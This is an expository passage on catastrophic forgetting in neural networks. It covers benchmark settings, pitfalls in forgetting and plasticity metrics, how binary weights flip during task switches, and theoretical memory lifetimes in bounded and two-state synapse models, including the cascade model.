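In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) ran split MNIST in all three settings, with 20 runs per method. The table shows some of their final average accuracies and the chance level, in percent.

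| Training method | Identity given | Identity not needed | Identity to be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay of 100 stored examples per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Elastic weight consolidation is almost perfect in the first column and nearly useless in the last. In the first, the tester tells the network which pair of digits an image belongs to, and each pair has its own output units, so zero never competes with nine. In the last, all ten outputs compete. A network that recognizes the latest pair perfectly and assigns every other image to one of those two digits scores about 20%, which is almost exactly the result for plain sequential training. The researchers suggest that protecting old weights doesn't help here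 because the network never sees ones and twos together, so preserving what it learned about each pair cannot teach it to tell a one from a two. Replay lets the network compare them by putting old and new digits in the same batch.

The gap between settings also depends on the benchmark. On ten permuted MNIST tasks, van de Ven and Tolias measured 94.7% accuracy for elastic weight consolidation when the network was given the task identity, and 94.3% when it didn't need the identity. Accuracy fell to 25.0% when the network had to identify the permutation as well as the digit. Permuted MNIST is usually used as a domain-incremental test, so a good result on it is little evidence of good class-incremental learning.

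### Reference runs

Accuracy has to be compared with the chance level, which is 1/c for c equally common classes. An accuracy of 60% is poor for a choice between two digits but respectable for a choice among 100 kinds of object. In class-incremental learning, the chance level can fall as tasks add classes. If each task adds two digits, a network that guessed at random among the digits seen so far would score 50% on the first pair after one task and 10% after five. Some of the measured forgetting would then come from the growing number of choices.

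Joint training, the usual upper reference, should use the same network and the same amount of training, and the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues did so. Sequential training on split MNIST took 2,000 steps for each of five tasks, and joint training took 10,000 steps on mixed batches. Chaudhry and colleagues use a jointly trained reference to define intransigence, the inability to learn a new task:

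I(k) = a*(k) − a(k,k)

where a*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a network trained on the data of tasks 1 to k together. Forgetting and intransigence usually trade off against each other, so a method should report both.

Networks trained on each task alone provide another reference point. A new full-size network trained on a single task shows how well that kind of network can learn the task without earlier training. Another option is to divide the available weights among several small networks, one per task. These cannot forget, because training on one task never changes the weights used for another, but the tester must specify which task each input belongs to. On split MNIST they reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly more than elastic weight consolidation achieved with one shared network. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias argue that the small networks are a better minimum standard for task-incremental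 learning than plain sequential training, which nearly every method beats.

### How scores mislead

A network can show little forgetting because it never learned the new task. In simulated circuits, Ibrahim tested both a uniform pull towards the connections' old values and a pull that was stronger on the connections that mattered more to the old task. At its strongest setting, the second kind cut forgetting from 0.257 to 0.005, averaged over 20 random circuits. But the final loss on the new task was 0.526, compared with about 0.51 before any training on that task in a representative run, so the circuits had kept the old task by learning essentially nothing new. When comparing circuit layouts, Ibrahim warns that low forgetting may reflect incomplete learning of the second task.

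To compare methods fairly, researchers need to vary their strength and measure how much forgetting remains at the same level of new learning. In the same experiments, with the strength parameter at 1, forgetting was 0.192 under the uniform pull and 0.036 under the weighted one. When Ibrahim raised the uniform pull's parameter to 10, it matched the weighted pull almost exactly on both forgetting and new-task loss. Over this range, weighting mostly acted as a stronger pull.

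Backward transfer has a similar weakness over long sequences. In *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cottart, Ballet and colleagues (2026) trained binary networks on 1,000 permuted MNIST tasks. Synaptic Metaplasticity, the consolidation method of Laborieux and colleagues, had a nearly perfect backward transfer of −0.09 percentage points, but its average accuracy on the last five tasks was 10.3%, about the level of guessing. The weights had become so hard to change that the network could no longer learn, so it had almost nothing to forget. The team's own method, BiMU, deliberately lets old information fade. It had a backward transfer of −81.9 points but scored 90.3% on the last five tasks.

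Cottart and colleagues conclude that late accuracy is more informative than backward transfer for diagnosing loss of plasticity. However, late accuracy is a poor measure of memory. BiMU's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 81.9 points, so it ended at an average of 18.1% or less, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Both measures are needed to show that the network could still learn but had forgotten most of what it had learned.

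To measure the loss of plasticity, the team introduced Maximum Memory Rigidity Resilience (MMRR):

MMRR(t) = 1 / (a_max − a(t) + ε)

Here a(t) is the accuracy on task t, a_max is the network's best accuracy on any task in the sequence, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a network's best accuracy was 95%, a current accuracy of 90% gives an MMRR of about 20, and 94% gives about 100. Synaptic Metaplasticity scored 1.64, which corresponds to a fall of about 61 percentage points from its best accuracy.

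MMRR compares a network only with itself, so a consistently poor network can score well. In a shorter test with 100 tasks, one version of BiMU forgot so quickly that its accuracy on the last five tasks was 27.1%. Its MMRR was 216, the same as that of a version that reached 90.3%. The formula also magnifies tiny differences near the peak. An MMRR of 216 corresponds to a gap of about 0.46 percentage points, and halving that gap would double the score.

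Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, measure plasticity more directly, one example at a time:

p = max(1 − L_after / L_before, 0)

Plasticity can be measured by comparing the loss on an example before the network updates its weights on it (L_before) with the loss afterward (L_after). The value is 1 if the update removes the loss entirely and 0 if it brings no improvement. A fall in the average value over the sequence indicates loss of plasticity. The measure needs no stored test sets, which suits a small device learning from a stream of data, but it does not measure how well the network still performs old tasks.

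Averages also don't show which tasks a network fails. In an example from the 2024 review by van de Ven and colleagues, one network scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and another scores the reverse. Both average 50%, but one has forgotten the first task and the other never learned the second. Publishing the whole accuracy matrix, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did in an appendix, removes the ambiguity.

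Average loss can fall even when a model forgets individual facts, as another invented example shows. Suppose a language model gives the correct answer to each of 1,000 questions a probability of 80%. Its average loss, the mean of −log p, is 0.223. Further training raises the probability to 85% for 990 questions and lowers it to 5% for the other ten, where a wrong answer is now the most probable. The average loss falls to 0.191, even though the model has forgotten ten facts. Loss can also rise without any answer changing, if every correct answer becomes slightly less probable but remains the most probable one. Su and Zhang's method avoids both errors by tracking the margin of each fact separately.

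### Comparing binary and full-precision networks fairly

A fair test of whether binary weights increase forgetting needs to train binary and full-precision networks on the same task sequence in the same setting. It should also match their single-task accuracy, because a network that learns less has less accuracy to lose. In Cottart and colleagues' networks with 100 hidden units, straight-through training reached 77.6% on a single permuted MNIST task, compared with 96.0% for plain full-precision training. Chance is 10%, so the binary network could lose about 68 points before falling to chance, and the full-precision network could lose 86. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the accuracy gained above chance would partly correct for this difference, but the ratio becomes unreliable when a network has learned very little.

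A binary network usually needs more units to match the accuracy of a full-precision one, and width itself affected forgetting in Taheri and colleagues' experiments. Researchers can instead compare the same architecture at two precisions, with equal numbers of weights, or compare networks that use the same total number of bits. With equal storage, the binary network could have 32 times as many weights as a network with 32-bit weights.

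A memory count in bits should include everything the device must store while learning. For the 100-unit networks, Cottart and colleagues calculated 0.95 megabytes for straight-through training of the binary network and 0.32 megabytes for plain full-precision training. The binary network needed three times as much memory because its optimizer, Adam, stored two extra numbers for every hidden weight. Synaptic Metaplasticity needed 1.84 megabytes, partly because it kept a separate set of normalization parameters for each of the 1,000 tasks.

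The amount of training can reverse the ranking of two methods. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks, each with the MNIST digits rotated by a different angle. With one epoch per task, backward transfer was −8 points for plain training and −19 for elastic weight consolidation. With five epochs, it was −40 for plain training and −11 for elastic weight consolidation. The extra epochs also raised plain training's accuracy right after each task from about 61% to 81%, as calculated from the summary scores, so the network had more to forget as well as more time to overwrite it. If a binary network needs more steps than a full-precision one to learn a task, comparing them after equal steps is a different experiment from comparing them at equal accuracy.

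Tuning matters just as much. Van de Ven and Tolias obtained much better results from elastic weight consolidation on task-incremental split MNIST than several earlier reports had, after searching a wider range of penalty strengths and choosing values several orders of magnitude above the usual ones. Cottart and colleagues treated methods fairly by giving each one 200 tuning trials, with a target that combined accuracy on the first task, on the current task and on all tasks so far. But for the 1,000-task test they tuned on sequences of only ten tasks, so a setting that gradually freezes the weights could look good during tuning and fail much later in the test.

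Binary and full-precision networks often differ in more than their weights. In the same study, the networks with straight-through training had binary activations and used Adam, while the plain full-precision baseline had ordinary activations and used simple gradient descent. Changing the activation function alone raised BiMU's accuracy after 100 tasks from 81.8% to 90.3%. Isolating the effect of binary weights would require using the same activations and optimizer in both networks.

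No single experiment can match the networks on accuracy, size and training steps. A reasonable design would compare them twice, first with equal numbers of weights and training steps, then with the binary network enlarged until both reach the same single-task accuracy. If the binary network forgot more in both comparisons, neither its smaller capacity nor a difference in initial accuracy would easily explain the result.

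## What happens to a binary weight when the task changes

A full-precision weight starts moving at the first training step on a new task, while a binary weight may keep its value for hundreds of steps and then switch to its other value. This can make forgetting either worse or milder.

### One weight through a task switch

Suppose straight-through training on task A leaves a hidden weight at 0.05, so its binary weight is +1. Training then switches to task B, whose gradients lower the hidden weight by 0.01 at every step. The first five steps bring it to zero without changing the network's output on either task. The sixth takes it to -0.01, and the binary weight flips from +1 to -1.

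A hidden weight of 3.0 takes 300 steps to reach zero under the same push. After 299 steps it is close to zero but still positive, so its movement has not affected the network's answers on task A, and test accuracy can't show that the weight is about to flip.

Flipping a binary weight changes the unit's weighted sum by twice the input on that connection. If the activations are binary too, the sum changes by 2, and the unit's output changes only if the sum was close enough to zero to change sign. In a unit with 1,000 inputs, if each product of input and weight is equally likely to be +1 or -1, a single flip changes the output for only about 2.5% of input patterns.

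Flips add up, though. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), a study of how networks withstand bit errors in their stored weights, gives the expected squared change in a unit's sum when each weight flips at random with probability p:

4p(1 − p)‖x‖² + 4p²(Σ xᵢwᵢ)²

Here xᵢ and wᵢ are the inputs and weights, and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. With 1,000 inputs of ±1 and a flip probability of 1%, the first term is 39.6 and the second is usually below 1. The weighted sum therefore typically changes by about 6, compared with its typical size of about 32. But flips during training are not random. If ten flips all lowered the weighted sum for the same old input, that sum would fall by 20.

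A whole network can still forget gradually, because its hidden weights cross zero at different times. If their distances from zero are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all move towards zero by 0.01 per step, about 1% of the weights flip each step.

### The cost to the old task

At a minimum of the old task's loss, moving one weight by d raises that loss by ½cd², where c is the curvature along that weight. Shifting a full-precision weight by 0.05 raises the loss by 0.00125c. Flipping a binary weight between −1 and +1 moves it by 2 and raises the loss by 2c, which is 1,600 times more. One flip therefore raises the loss as much as shifting 1,600 full-precision weights by 0.05 each, provided that the weights act independently and have the same curvature.

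A binary solution is usually not such a minimum, however. The best value for a weight could be 0.3 or 1.5, but the network can only use +1 or -1, so the loss generally still slopes at the solution that training finds. This adds a first-order term, and the change in loss from a flip becomes

−2wg + 2c

where w is the binary weight before the flip and g is the slope of the old loss there. If the loss is a parabola with its lowest point at v, flipping the weight from +1 to -1 costs exactly 2cv. The cost is 2c when v is 1, and 3c when v is 1.5. It is only 0.2c when v is 0.1, and zero when v is 0, since +1 and -1 are then equally good. Some flips are therefore almost harmless to the old task.

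The formula also explains why, as Helwegen and colleagues observed, the gradient in a binary network is only weakly related to the change in loss from a flip. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny step well because the curvature term is negligible, but a flip changes the weight by 2, and the curvature term may then be the larger one. The gradient can therefore keep pointing toward a flip that would make even the new task worse.

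The ratio of 1,600 also depends on the scale of the weights, because many binary networks multiply each layer's weights by a scaling factor. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which trains language models with binary weights, uses a fixed factor for each layer equal to the average magnitude of its initial weights. If that factor were 0.02, a flip would change the effective weight by 0.04. Starting from a minimum of the loss, this would raise the loss by 0.0008c, less than the full-precision shift of 0.05 would. A flip is therefore always large relative to the weight itself but can be smaller than the changes that full-precision training makes.

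### How coarse weights can protect the old task

The same coarseness can prevent forgetting, because an update that does not take the hidden weight across zero has no effect on the old task. Suppose task B pushes the hidden weight of 3.0 down by 0.01 per step for 200 steps and training then stops. The hidden weight ends at 1.0, so the binary weight is still +1 and has caused no forgetting. A full-precision weight that moved the same distance of 2 from a minimum of the old loss would have raised that loss by 2c, as much as a complete flip of the binary weight.

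Gradients that keep changing direction do even less harm. If each step moves a hidden weight up or down by 0.01 at random, its typical distance from the starting point after T steps is 0.01√T. A hidden weight of 0.5 would need about 2,500 such steps before zero was within its typical range, compared with 50 steps if they all moved it toward zero. Over 100 random steps, a full-precision weight would typically move by 0.1 and raise the old loss by 0.005c on average, while the binary weight would almost certainly not have changed.

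Updates to a hidden weight have no effect on its binary weight until the hidden weight crosses zero. This dead zone can limit forgetting if a few weights near zero flip early and solve task B, because the gradients then shrink and the remaining hidden weights may never cross zero. In that case, task A loses only what depended on the flipped weights. If task B requires many flips, the dead zone only delays the damage to task A.

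A dead zone can also be so wide that the network can't learn at all. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* describes a training rule that stores two to eight extra bits for each binary weight, in place of a 32-bit hidden weight and the optimizer's running averages. With so few bits, the stored number can only move in coarse steps. When the rule rounded each result to the nearest step, training halted at every bit width because rounding erased the small updates. Such a network would keep its old task perfectly but never learn a new one. Rounding at random solved the problem. If the steps are 0.25 apart, an update of 0.01 moves the stored number by a full step 4% of the time, which gives the right movement on average.

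### Why the protection runs out

Long training on task A makes its weights somewhat resistant to task B, as Helwegen and colleagues' view of hidden weights as inertia suggests. A hidden weight of 3.0 takes 300 steps to change sign, 60 times as many as one of 0.05. But 300 steps is only half an epoch on permuted MNIST with batches of 100 images.

Standard training also does not make a large hidden weight harder to move back toward zero, as Laborieux and colleagues point out. The update is the learning rate times the gradient, whatever the size of the hidden weight, so 3.0 falls to 2.99 as easily as 0.05 falls to 0.04. Even where a hidden weight's size reflects its importance to the old task, which the same researchers proved for a simple kind of loss, a larger size only delays the binary weight's change of sign.

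Clipping the hidden weights to between -1 and 1 shortens that delay. A hidden weight can then never reach 3.0, and a steady push of 0.01 per step toward zero brings any weight there within 100 steps. A weight that training on task A pushed in one direction for 100,000 steps therefore takes no longer to flip than one it pushed for 100.

The size of a hidden weight matters only relative to the size of the updates. Helwegen and colleagues proved that multiplying the learning rate and the initial hidden weights by the same number leaves every binary weight unchanged throughout training. The proof assumes no clipping and a gradient estimate that does not depend on the hidden weight's magnitude. These conditions rarely hold exactly, but they saw the expected effect in practice. With plain gradient descent and a common initialization method, a learning rate of 1 worked much better than 0.01. Multiplying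 the initial weights by 0.01 produced the same improvement at the lower rate.

Lowering the learning rate after task A therefore adds inertia to every weight at once. At a tenth of the rate, the hidden weight of 3.0 takes 3,000 steps to reach zero, and the weights that task B needs to change are also ten times slower. A lower rate makes each movement smaller in a full-precision network, but in a binary network it only delays the flips, which stay the same size.

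### Weights that flip back and forth

As a full-precision weight approaches the value that task B needs, the gradient shrinks and the weight settles. In a binary network, a hidden weight can drift without changing the output as long as its sign stays the same, so the drift does not shrink the gradient, which can produce a cycle.

Suppose task B's loss is ½(w − 0.9)², so its ideal weight is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.01. A full-precision weight starting at +1 would fall to 0.9 and stop. For a binary weight of +1, the gradient is 0.1 at every step, which lowers the hidden weight by 0.001 each time until it falls below zero. The binary weight then flips to -1, where the gradient is -1.9, so the next step raises the hidden weight by 0.019. The binary weight returns to +1, and the hidden weight starts to fall slowly again.

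In the resulting cycle, the binary weight spends 19 steps at +1 and one at -1, so its average is 0.9, the best value for task B. Delta-sigma modulators, circuits that represent intermediate values by switching between two levels, use the same principle, and *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* describes its own rule as a delta-sigma modulator. But the network uses only the weight's current value, never the average. Task B's loss is 0.005 when the weight is +1 and 1.805 when it is -1. If task A also favours +1, the loss on both tasks rises on one step in 20, and the weight's final value depends on when training stops.

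Large networks are less regular, since other weights change at the same time and every batch has a different gradient. But Laborieux and colleagues found that hidden weights close to zero switched sign repeatedly. Tests of forgetting run a few steps apart may therefore give different accuracies on an old task even if the network has lost nothing permanently.

Helwegen and colleagues suspected that momentum, which averages each update with earlier ones, helps binary training mainly by reducing this rapid switching. Their own optimizer, Bop, has no hidden weights. It keeps a moving average of each weight's gradient:

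m ← (1 − γ)m + γg

Here g is the current gradient and γ is a small number that sets how quickly the average adapts. The weight flips only if the average's magnitude exceeds a threshold τ and the average has the same sign as the weight, meaning that a flip should lower the loss. In the example above, the average would approach 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 would keep the weight at +1 and end the cycle. However, a high threshold can also block a weak but consistent signal forever.

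Bop reached 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9% for a carefully tuned method with hidden weights. With the threshold set to zero, accuracy on held-out images became unstable and declined over time. With large values of γ, many weights flipped at each step, and the network learned quickly at first but ended with poor accuracy.

None of these experiments used a task sequence, but Bop's design could make forgetting faster in one. Suppose task A pushes a weight towards +1 with constant strength for 10,000 steps, and task B then pushes equally hard towards -1. An unclipped hidden weight that started at zero needs 10,000 steps to return there. With γ at 0.001, Bop's average crosses zero after about 693 steps, no matter how long task A lasted. Helwegen and colleagues criticised the long memory of hidden weights as an "undue dependency on old information". This is reasonable when training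 on one dataset, but in a task sequence the old information may be worth keeping.

*Navigating the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) instead uses an accumulator that adds up gradients and flips the weight when the total against its current value reaches 1. The accumulator then resets to zero, so the opposing gradients must total 1 again before the weight can flip back. With a hidden weight, a small opposing gradient can reverse a flip, because the hidden weight is only just past zero. In the example, ignoring a small decay in the accumulator, this rule keeps the weight at +1 for 1,000 steps and then at -1 for about 53. The weight flips much less often than it does with a hidden weight, but it stays at the wrong value longer each time.

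The decay itself could matter at a task switch. At each step, every accumulator in a layer keeps a fraction of its total equal to one minus the share of the layer's weights that flipped in the previous step. If a new task flips 10% of the weights in one step, every accumulator keeps only 90% of its total at the next. A burst of flips would therefore shrink the totals that protect the unflipped weights.

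### Cutting the hidden weight to one bit

Removing the hidden record altogether would show how much it contributes. Colombo, Pittorino and Roveri (2025), in *Training multi-layer binary neural networks with random local binary error signals*, tried this with a training method that uses small integers and no gradients. Each hidden weight is normally an 8-bit integer. Every layer has its own fixed random classifier, which turns the layer's activations into a guess at the correct class. Training then works as follows:

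1. A layer learns from an example only if its guess is wrong or wins by too small a margin.
2. The method divides the layer's units into groups. In each group, it selects the unit with the wrong output whose weighted sum is closest to zero, since that unit is the easiest to correct.
3. It changes each of that unit's hidden weights by h ← h + 2xt, where x is the input on that connection and t is the output the unit should have given. Both are +1 or -1, so the hidden weight moves by exactly 2.
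4. In a separate reinforcement step, it moves randomly chosen hidden weights 2 further from zero.

The hidden weights start at +1 or -1 and always move by 2, so they remain odd and never reach zero. A value of 7 becomes negative after four opposing updates, passing through 5, 3 and 1. The largest 8-bit value, 127, takes 64 updates. These updates can be far apart, because the method worked best when it corrected only about 1% of a layer's units at each step.

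Reinforcement builds up a weight's inertia regardless of the weight's importance. In a layer of 135 units, with the main experiments' settings, each hidden weight initially has a 3.4% chance of being reinforced each time the reinforcement step runs. This chance falls as the network makes fewer training errors.

To study forgetting, Colombo and colleagues reduced the number of bits in the hidden weights of networks with two hidden layers of 135 units each. At one bit, only the binary weight remains, and any opposing update flips it at once. They concluded that learning effectively without the extra bits is a substantial challenge, "particularly due to catastrophic forgetting", and elsewhere called the evidence preliminary. In the main experiments, networks of the same size reached 92.3% accuracy on synthetic patterns, 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST, 81.2% on CIFAR-10 and 88.8% on Imagenette. For CIFAR-10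 and Imagenette, they used image features from a separate pretrained network.

However, each network in the one-bit test was trained on a single dataset, so the test concerns interference between examples, not between tasks. Suppose 60% of the updates to a weight favour +1 and 40% favour -1. A one-bit weight takes the direction of the latest update, so it is wrong 40% of the time. An integer hidden weight adds up the updates. After 100 updates it has about a 98% chance of being positive, and it can stay positive even when the last few updates favour -1.

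A one-bit network can perform badly because it never combines the evidence from its examples, which is as much a failure to learn as to remember. Cutting the hidden weight to one bit also disables reinforcement, because the weight has no larger value to move to. Testing for catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense would require training networks with different numbers of hidden bits on a sequence of tasks.

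Hidden bits may help there too, because they keep a running vote of past updates, but only for a time. Task B's updates eventually outweigh task A's, and an 8-bit counter cannot record a majority larger than its range. A weight with no hidden value would flip at the first opposing update, which is also why memories in simple two-state synapses can be short-lived.

The group's next algorithm, *BEP* (Colombo, Pittorino and colleagues, 2025), still uses integer hidden weights but replaces the separate classifiers with binary error signals that travel back from the output through all the layers. This raised accuracy by up to 6.89 percentage points over the earlier method. Their memory comparison assumes 16 bits for each hidden weight, so the most extreme value would change sign only after 16,384 consecutive opposing updates.

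They also showed why steady progress in the hidden weights can produce sudden changes in the output. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, and every hidden weight has magnitude 7 and the wrong sign for a particular example. Each correction moves all the hidden weights in the right direction, but the unit's weighted sum stays at -1,000 for three corrections and jumps to +1,000 at the fourth. In practice, the hidden weights have different magnitudes, so the change is more gradual.

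Colombo and colleagues state that the inertia of the integer hidden weights mitigates catastrophic forgetting. They cite the original work on elastic weight consolidation in support, but that method estimates how important each weight is, and integer hidden weights have no equivalent estimate. In the new experiments, they again trained each network on one dataset at a time.

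## How long a memory lasts in two-state synapses

A weight that flips at every opposing update stores only the latest update. Neuroscientists encountered this problem well before engineers trained deep binary networks. In models of memory, the weight is the strength of a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. Some experiments suggest that a synapse has only a few distinguishable strengths, perhaps just two.

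Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, recalls a project of the early 1990s, led by Daniel Amit, to build a memory network on an electronic chip, with transistors imitating neurons and synapses. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store practically nothing. Earlier theorists had missed this problem because their models put no limits on synaptic strengths. Amit and Fusi (1994), in *Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses*, then showed that if each synapse has a finite number of stable states, the number of memories a constantly learning network retains may grow only as the logarithm of its size.

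### The ideal-observer calculation

A network has N synapses, each +1 or -1. A memory is a random pattern of N desired values, each equally likely to be +1 or -1, and is independent of every other memory. When the network stores a memory, each synapse takes its desired value with probability q and otherwise stays as it is.

An ideal observer, who can read every synapse, later checks whether the memory is still there. The observer compares the weights with the pattern, adding 1 for each match and subtracting 1 for each mismatch. If the weights are unrelated to the pattern, the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √N, which is the noise. Right after storage, about qN synapses hold the desired value because of this memory and the others match only by chance, so the average score, or signal, is qN.

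Each later memory overwrites a given synapse with probability q. After t more memories, the surviving signal is qN(1 − q)ᵗ, or about qN·e^(−qt) when q is small. Dividing by the noise gives

signal-to-noise ratio = q√N · e^(−qt)

The lifetime is the time at which this ratio falls to 1:

lifetime = ln(q√N) / q

With q = 0.01 and a million synapses, the ratio starts at 10 and the memory lasts for about 230 further memories. With a hundred million synapses, the ratio starts at 100, but the lifetime only doubles, to about 460 memories, because the ratio decays exponentially and falls by a factor of ten about every 230 memories.

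In *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005) applied the result to biological synapses. They assumed that about once every five seconds, each synapse undergoes an event that could change it, and that every such event succeeds. A memory then lasts about 30 seconds if it is stored in a million synapses, and about a minute if it is stored in a billion.

A ratio of 1 is also a very lenient standard. With a million synapses, it corresponds to a score of 1,000, which means 50.05% of the weights match the pattern instead of the 50% expected by chance. An ideal observer may barely be able to tell that the memory was once stored, but a network that needed those weights to classify images would have failed long before the ratio fell to 1.

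### Slower learning and sparser memories

A smaller q protects old memories and weakens new ones. The lifetime is longest when q = e/√N, where it equals √N/e. If q is set to this value for each N, the lifetime grows with the square root of N instead of its logarithm. For a million synapses, the best q is 0.0027 and the lifetime is 368 memories. For a hundred million, the lifetime is about 3,680.

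The best q makes the first trace faint, with a signal-to-noise ratio that starts at e, about 2.7, however many synapses there are. Fusi and colleagues object that people's memories are vivid at first and fade later, and that q would have to be finely tuned to the size of the population.

Amit and Fusi found another way to make memories last in two-state synapses, which is to activate only a few neurons for each memory so that storing it changes fewer synapses. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, explain that if a fraction f of the neurons is active, some learning rules change as few as f² of the synapses. With 1% of the neurons active, that is one synapse in 10,000, and forgetting takes roughly 10,000 times as long. In the extreme case, two-state synapses can store a number of memories almost proportional to the square of the number of neurons, though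 each memory then contains less information.

### Limits or discreteness?

Unlike the weights in the older theory, two-state synapses have limited strength and no intermediate values. Separating the effects of these two differences requires a comparison with continuous weights.

Suppose first that a weight is unbounded and that each memory adds +1 or -1 to it. Old contributions never shrink, so every memory keeps its full signal of N. After T memories, the others contribute noise of about √(NT), which makes the signal-to-noise ratio √(N/T). This ratio is the same for every memory, old or new, so they all reach the noise level together, when T = N. A million synapses therefore hold about a million memories, compared with at most 368 for two-state synapses. After a million memories, the typical weight has a magnitude of 1,000 and is still growing.

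If the observer reads only the sign of each weight, the signal-to-noise ratio is multiplied by √(2/π), about 0.8, and the lifetime falls from N to about 0.64N, provided that the full running total is kept for each weight during learning. Fusi and colleagues reject this arrangement as a model of biology, comparing it to imposing physical limits only at the end of an animal's life. A computer can easily keep these totals, though, and the unclipped hidden weight in straight-through training is a running total of this kind.

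Now give the weight limits but keep it continuous. Each memory moves it a fraction a of the way towards the desired value x, which is +1 or -1:

w ← w + a(x − w)

Although the weight can take any value between -1 and +1, forgetting is still exponential because each later memory multiplies an older memory's contribution by 1 − a. For small a, the signal-to-noise ratio after t further memories is about √(2aN)·e^(−at), where N is the number of synapses. The lifetime therefore again grows logarithmically with N. With a = 0.01, a million synapses keep a memory for about 490 further memories, and a hundred million keep it for about 720. *Learning Only When Necessary* (2005) states that memories in bounded synapses decay exponentially if the synaptic changes cannot be arbitrarily small.

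Limits on the weights make forgetting exponential, and discreteness restricts how far slower learning can postpone it. At the same learning rate of 0.01, the continuous weights start with a ratio of 141 and the two-state synapses with only 10, so the continuous weights can learn much more slowly. Their best rate is e/(2N), which gives a lifetime of N/e, or 368,000 memories for a million synapses. But such small steps are useful only if each weight has on the order of √N distinguishable levels, here about a thousand.

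Synapses with m levels of strength lie between these extremes. Fusi and colleagues report that such synapses can lengthen memory lifetimes by a factor of m² if strengthening and weakening are equally common. The weight then follows a random walk, which takes about m² steps to cross m levels. This gain is lost if strengthening and weakening are unbalanced. With 100 levels and balanced steps of one level, a trace falls to 37% of its strength after about 2,000 memories. If 62.5% of the steps go upwards, the weights collect near the upper limit and the same loss takes only about 30 memories. Adding more levels does not lengthen this time.

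In 2007, Stefano Fusi and Larry Abbott compared hard limits on a synapse's weight, where steps keep their full size until the weight reaches the end of its range, with soft limits, where steps shrink as the weight approaches it. According to *Non-linear Memristive Synaptic Dynamics for Efficient Unsupervised Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, hard limits gave better memory only when strengthening and weakening were balanced. In *Soft-bound synaptic plasticity increases storage capacity* (2012), van Rossum, Shippi and Barrett reported that soft limits were about 18% better on several measures of storage. This advantage is small compared with the differences between the designs above, which are factors of a hundred or more.

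### The cascade model

Memories would last much longer if they faded as a power law. When the signal-to-noise ratio falls as √N·t^(−k), the lifetime is N^(1/(2k)), which equals √N for k = 1 and N for k = ½. Fusi and colleagues note that human forgetting seems to follow power laws, with k below 1.

Many exponential decays with widely different speeds can add up to something close to a power law. The cascade model builds this range of speeds into every synapse. The weight still has two values, but behind each value is a ladder of n hidden states:

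- An event that opposes the current value flips the weight with probability 1 in the first state, ½ in the second, ¼ in the third, and so on. The flipped weight starts in the first state of the other ladder.
- An event that agrees with the current value leaves the weight alone but may move the synapse one state deeper, with a probability that also halves from state to state.

A synapse near the top of its ladder learns quickly, but one that many events have pushed in the same direction sits deep in it and rarely flips, which is a form of metaplasticity.

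In simulations, the trace decayed roughly as t^(−3/4), and Fusi and colleagues fitted the formula

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ 12√N / [5n(1 + t^(3/4))]

This decay holds until t is around 2^(n−1), when even the deepest states start to turn over and the decay becomes exponential. For a million synapses and 15 states per ladder, the ratio starts at 160 and the lifetime is about 860 events. Simple two-state synapses at their best start at 2.7 and last 368 events, so the cascade more than doubles the lifetime and starts with a ratio about 60 times higher. Fusi and colleagues also give a lifetime of 14 hours for a million synapses, at one event every five seconds, but that estimate uses only the scaling N^(2/3) and leaves out the constants. With the constants included, the fitted formula gives about 72 minutes.

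A simpler way to get a power law is to mix synapses with different fixed values of q, some fast and some slow. Fusi and colleagues chose such a mixture to match the cascade as closely as possible, but it did worse for every cascade size they tested. A synapse with a fixed q flips as readily after a hundred agreeing events as after one, whereas repeated agreeing events make a cascade synapse less likely to flip. The cascade also tolerated imbalance much better than a synapse with 15 strength levels. Adjusting the probabilities of moving deeper into the cascade to suit the imbalance removed almost all of the remaining loss.

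### A ceiling for every two-valued synapse

The cascade is one design among countless possible ones. Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *A memory frontier for complex synapses*, considered all synapses with two strengths and M internal states, whatever the probabilities of moving between those states. They proved two limits. The signal-to-noise ratio can never start above √N, and the area under its curve over time can never exceed √N(M − 1). Together these give a ceiling at every age t:

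- up to t = M − 1, the ratio is at most √N · e^(−t/(M−1))
- after that, it is at most √N(M − 1) / (e·t)

The lifetime is therefore at most √N(M − 1)/e. With M = 2 this is √N/e, the longest lifetime a simple two-state synapse can achieve. A cascade with 15 states per ladder has M = 30, so with a million synapses a memory lasts at most until about 10,700 more have been stored.

A synapse design that comes close to the ceiling at one age does worse at others, so no synapse follows it at every age. At early ages, even the best models Lahiri and Ganguli found fell short of the ceiling, so the true limit there may be lower. The proof also shows that the cascade's fitted law, N^(2/3), cannot hold for arbitrarily large populations. The number of states the cascade needs grows only as the logarithm of N, so the ceiling rises roughly as √N·log N, which N^(2/3) must eventually exceed. Benna and Fusi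 describe the cascade's decay as 1/t and its lifetime as proportional to √N.

At late ages, the designs nearest the ceiling are chains in which each event moves the synapse one step up or down. Integer hidden weights form such a chain, with 128 possible values in the 8-bit version that Colombo and colleagues used. If a million of these weights stored random, balanced memories, and every memory moved every hidden weight by one step, the signal-to-noise ratio would start at 2√N/M, or about 16, where N is the number of weights and M is the number of values. A memory would then last while about 9,900 others were stored, compared with about 180 for simple two-state synapses with the same starting ratio.

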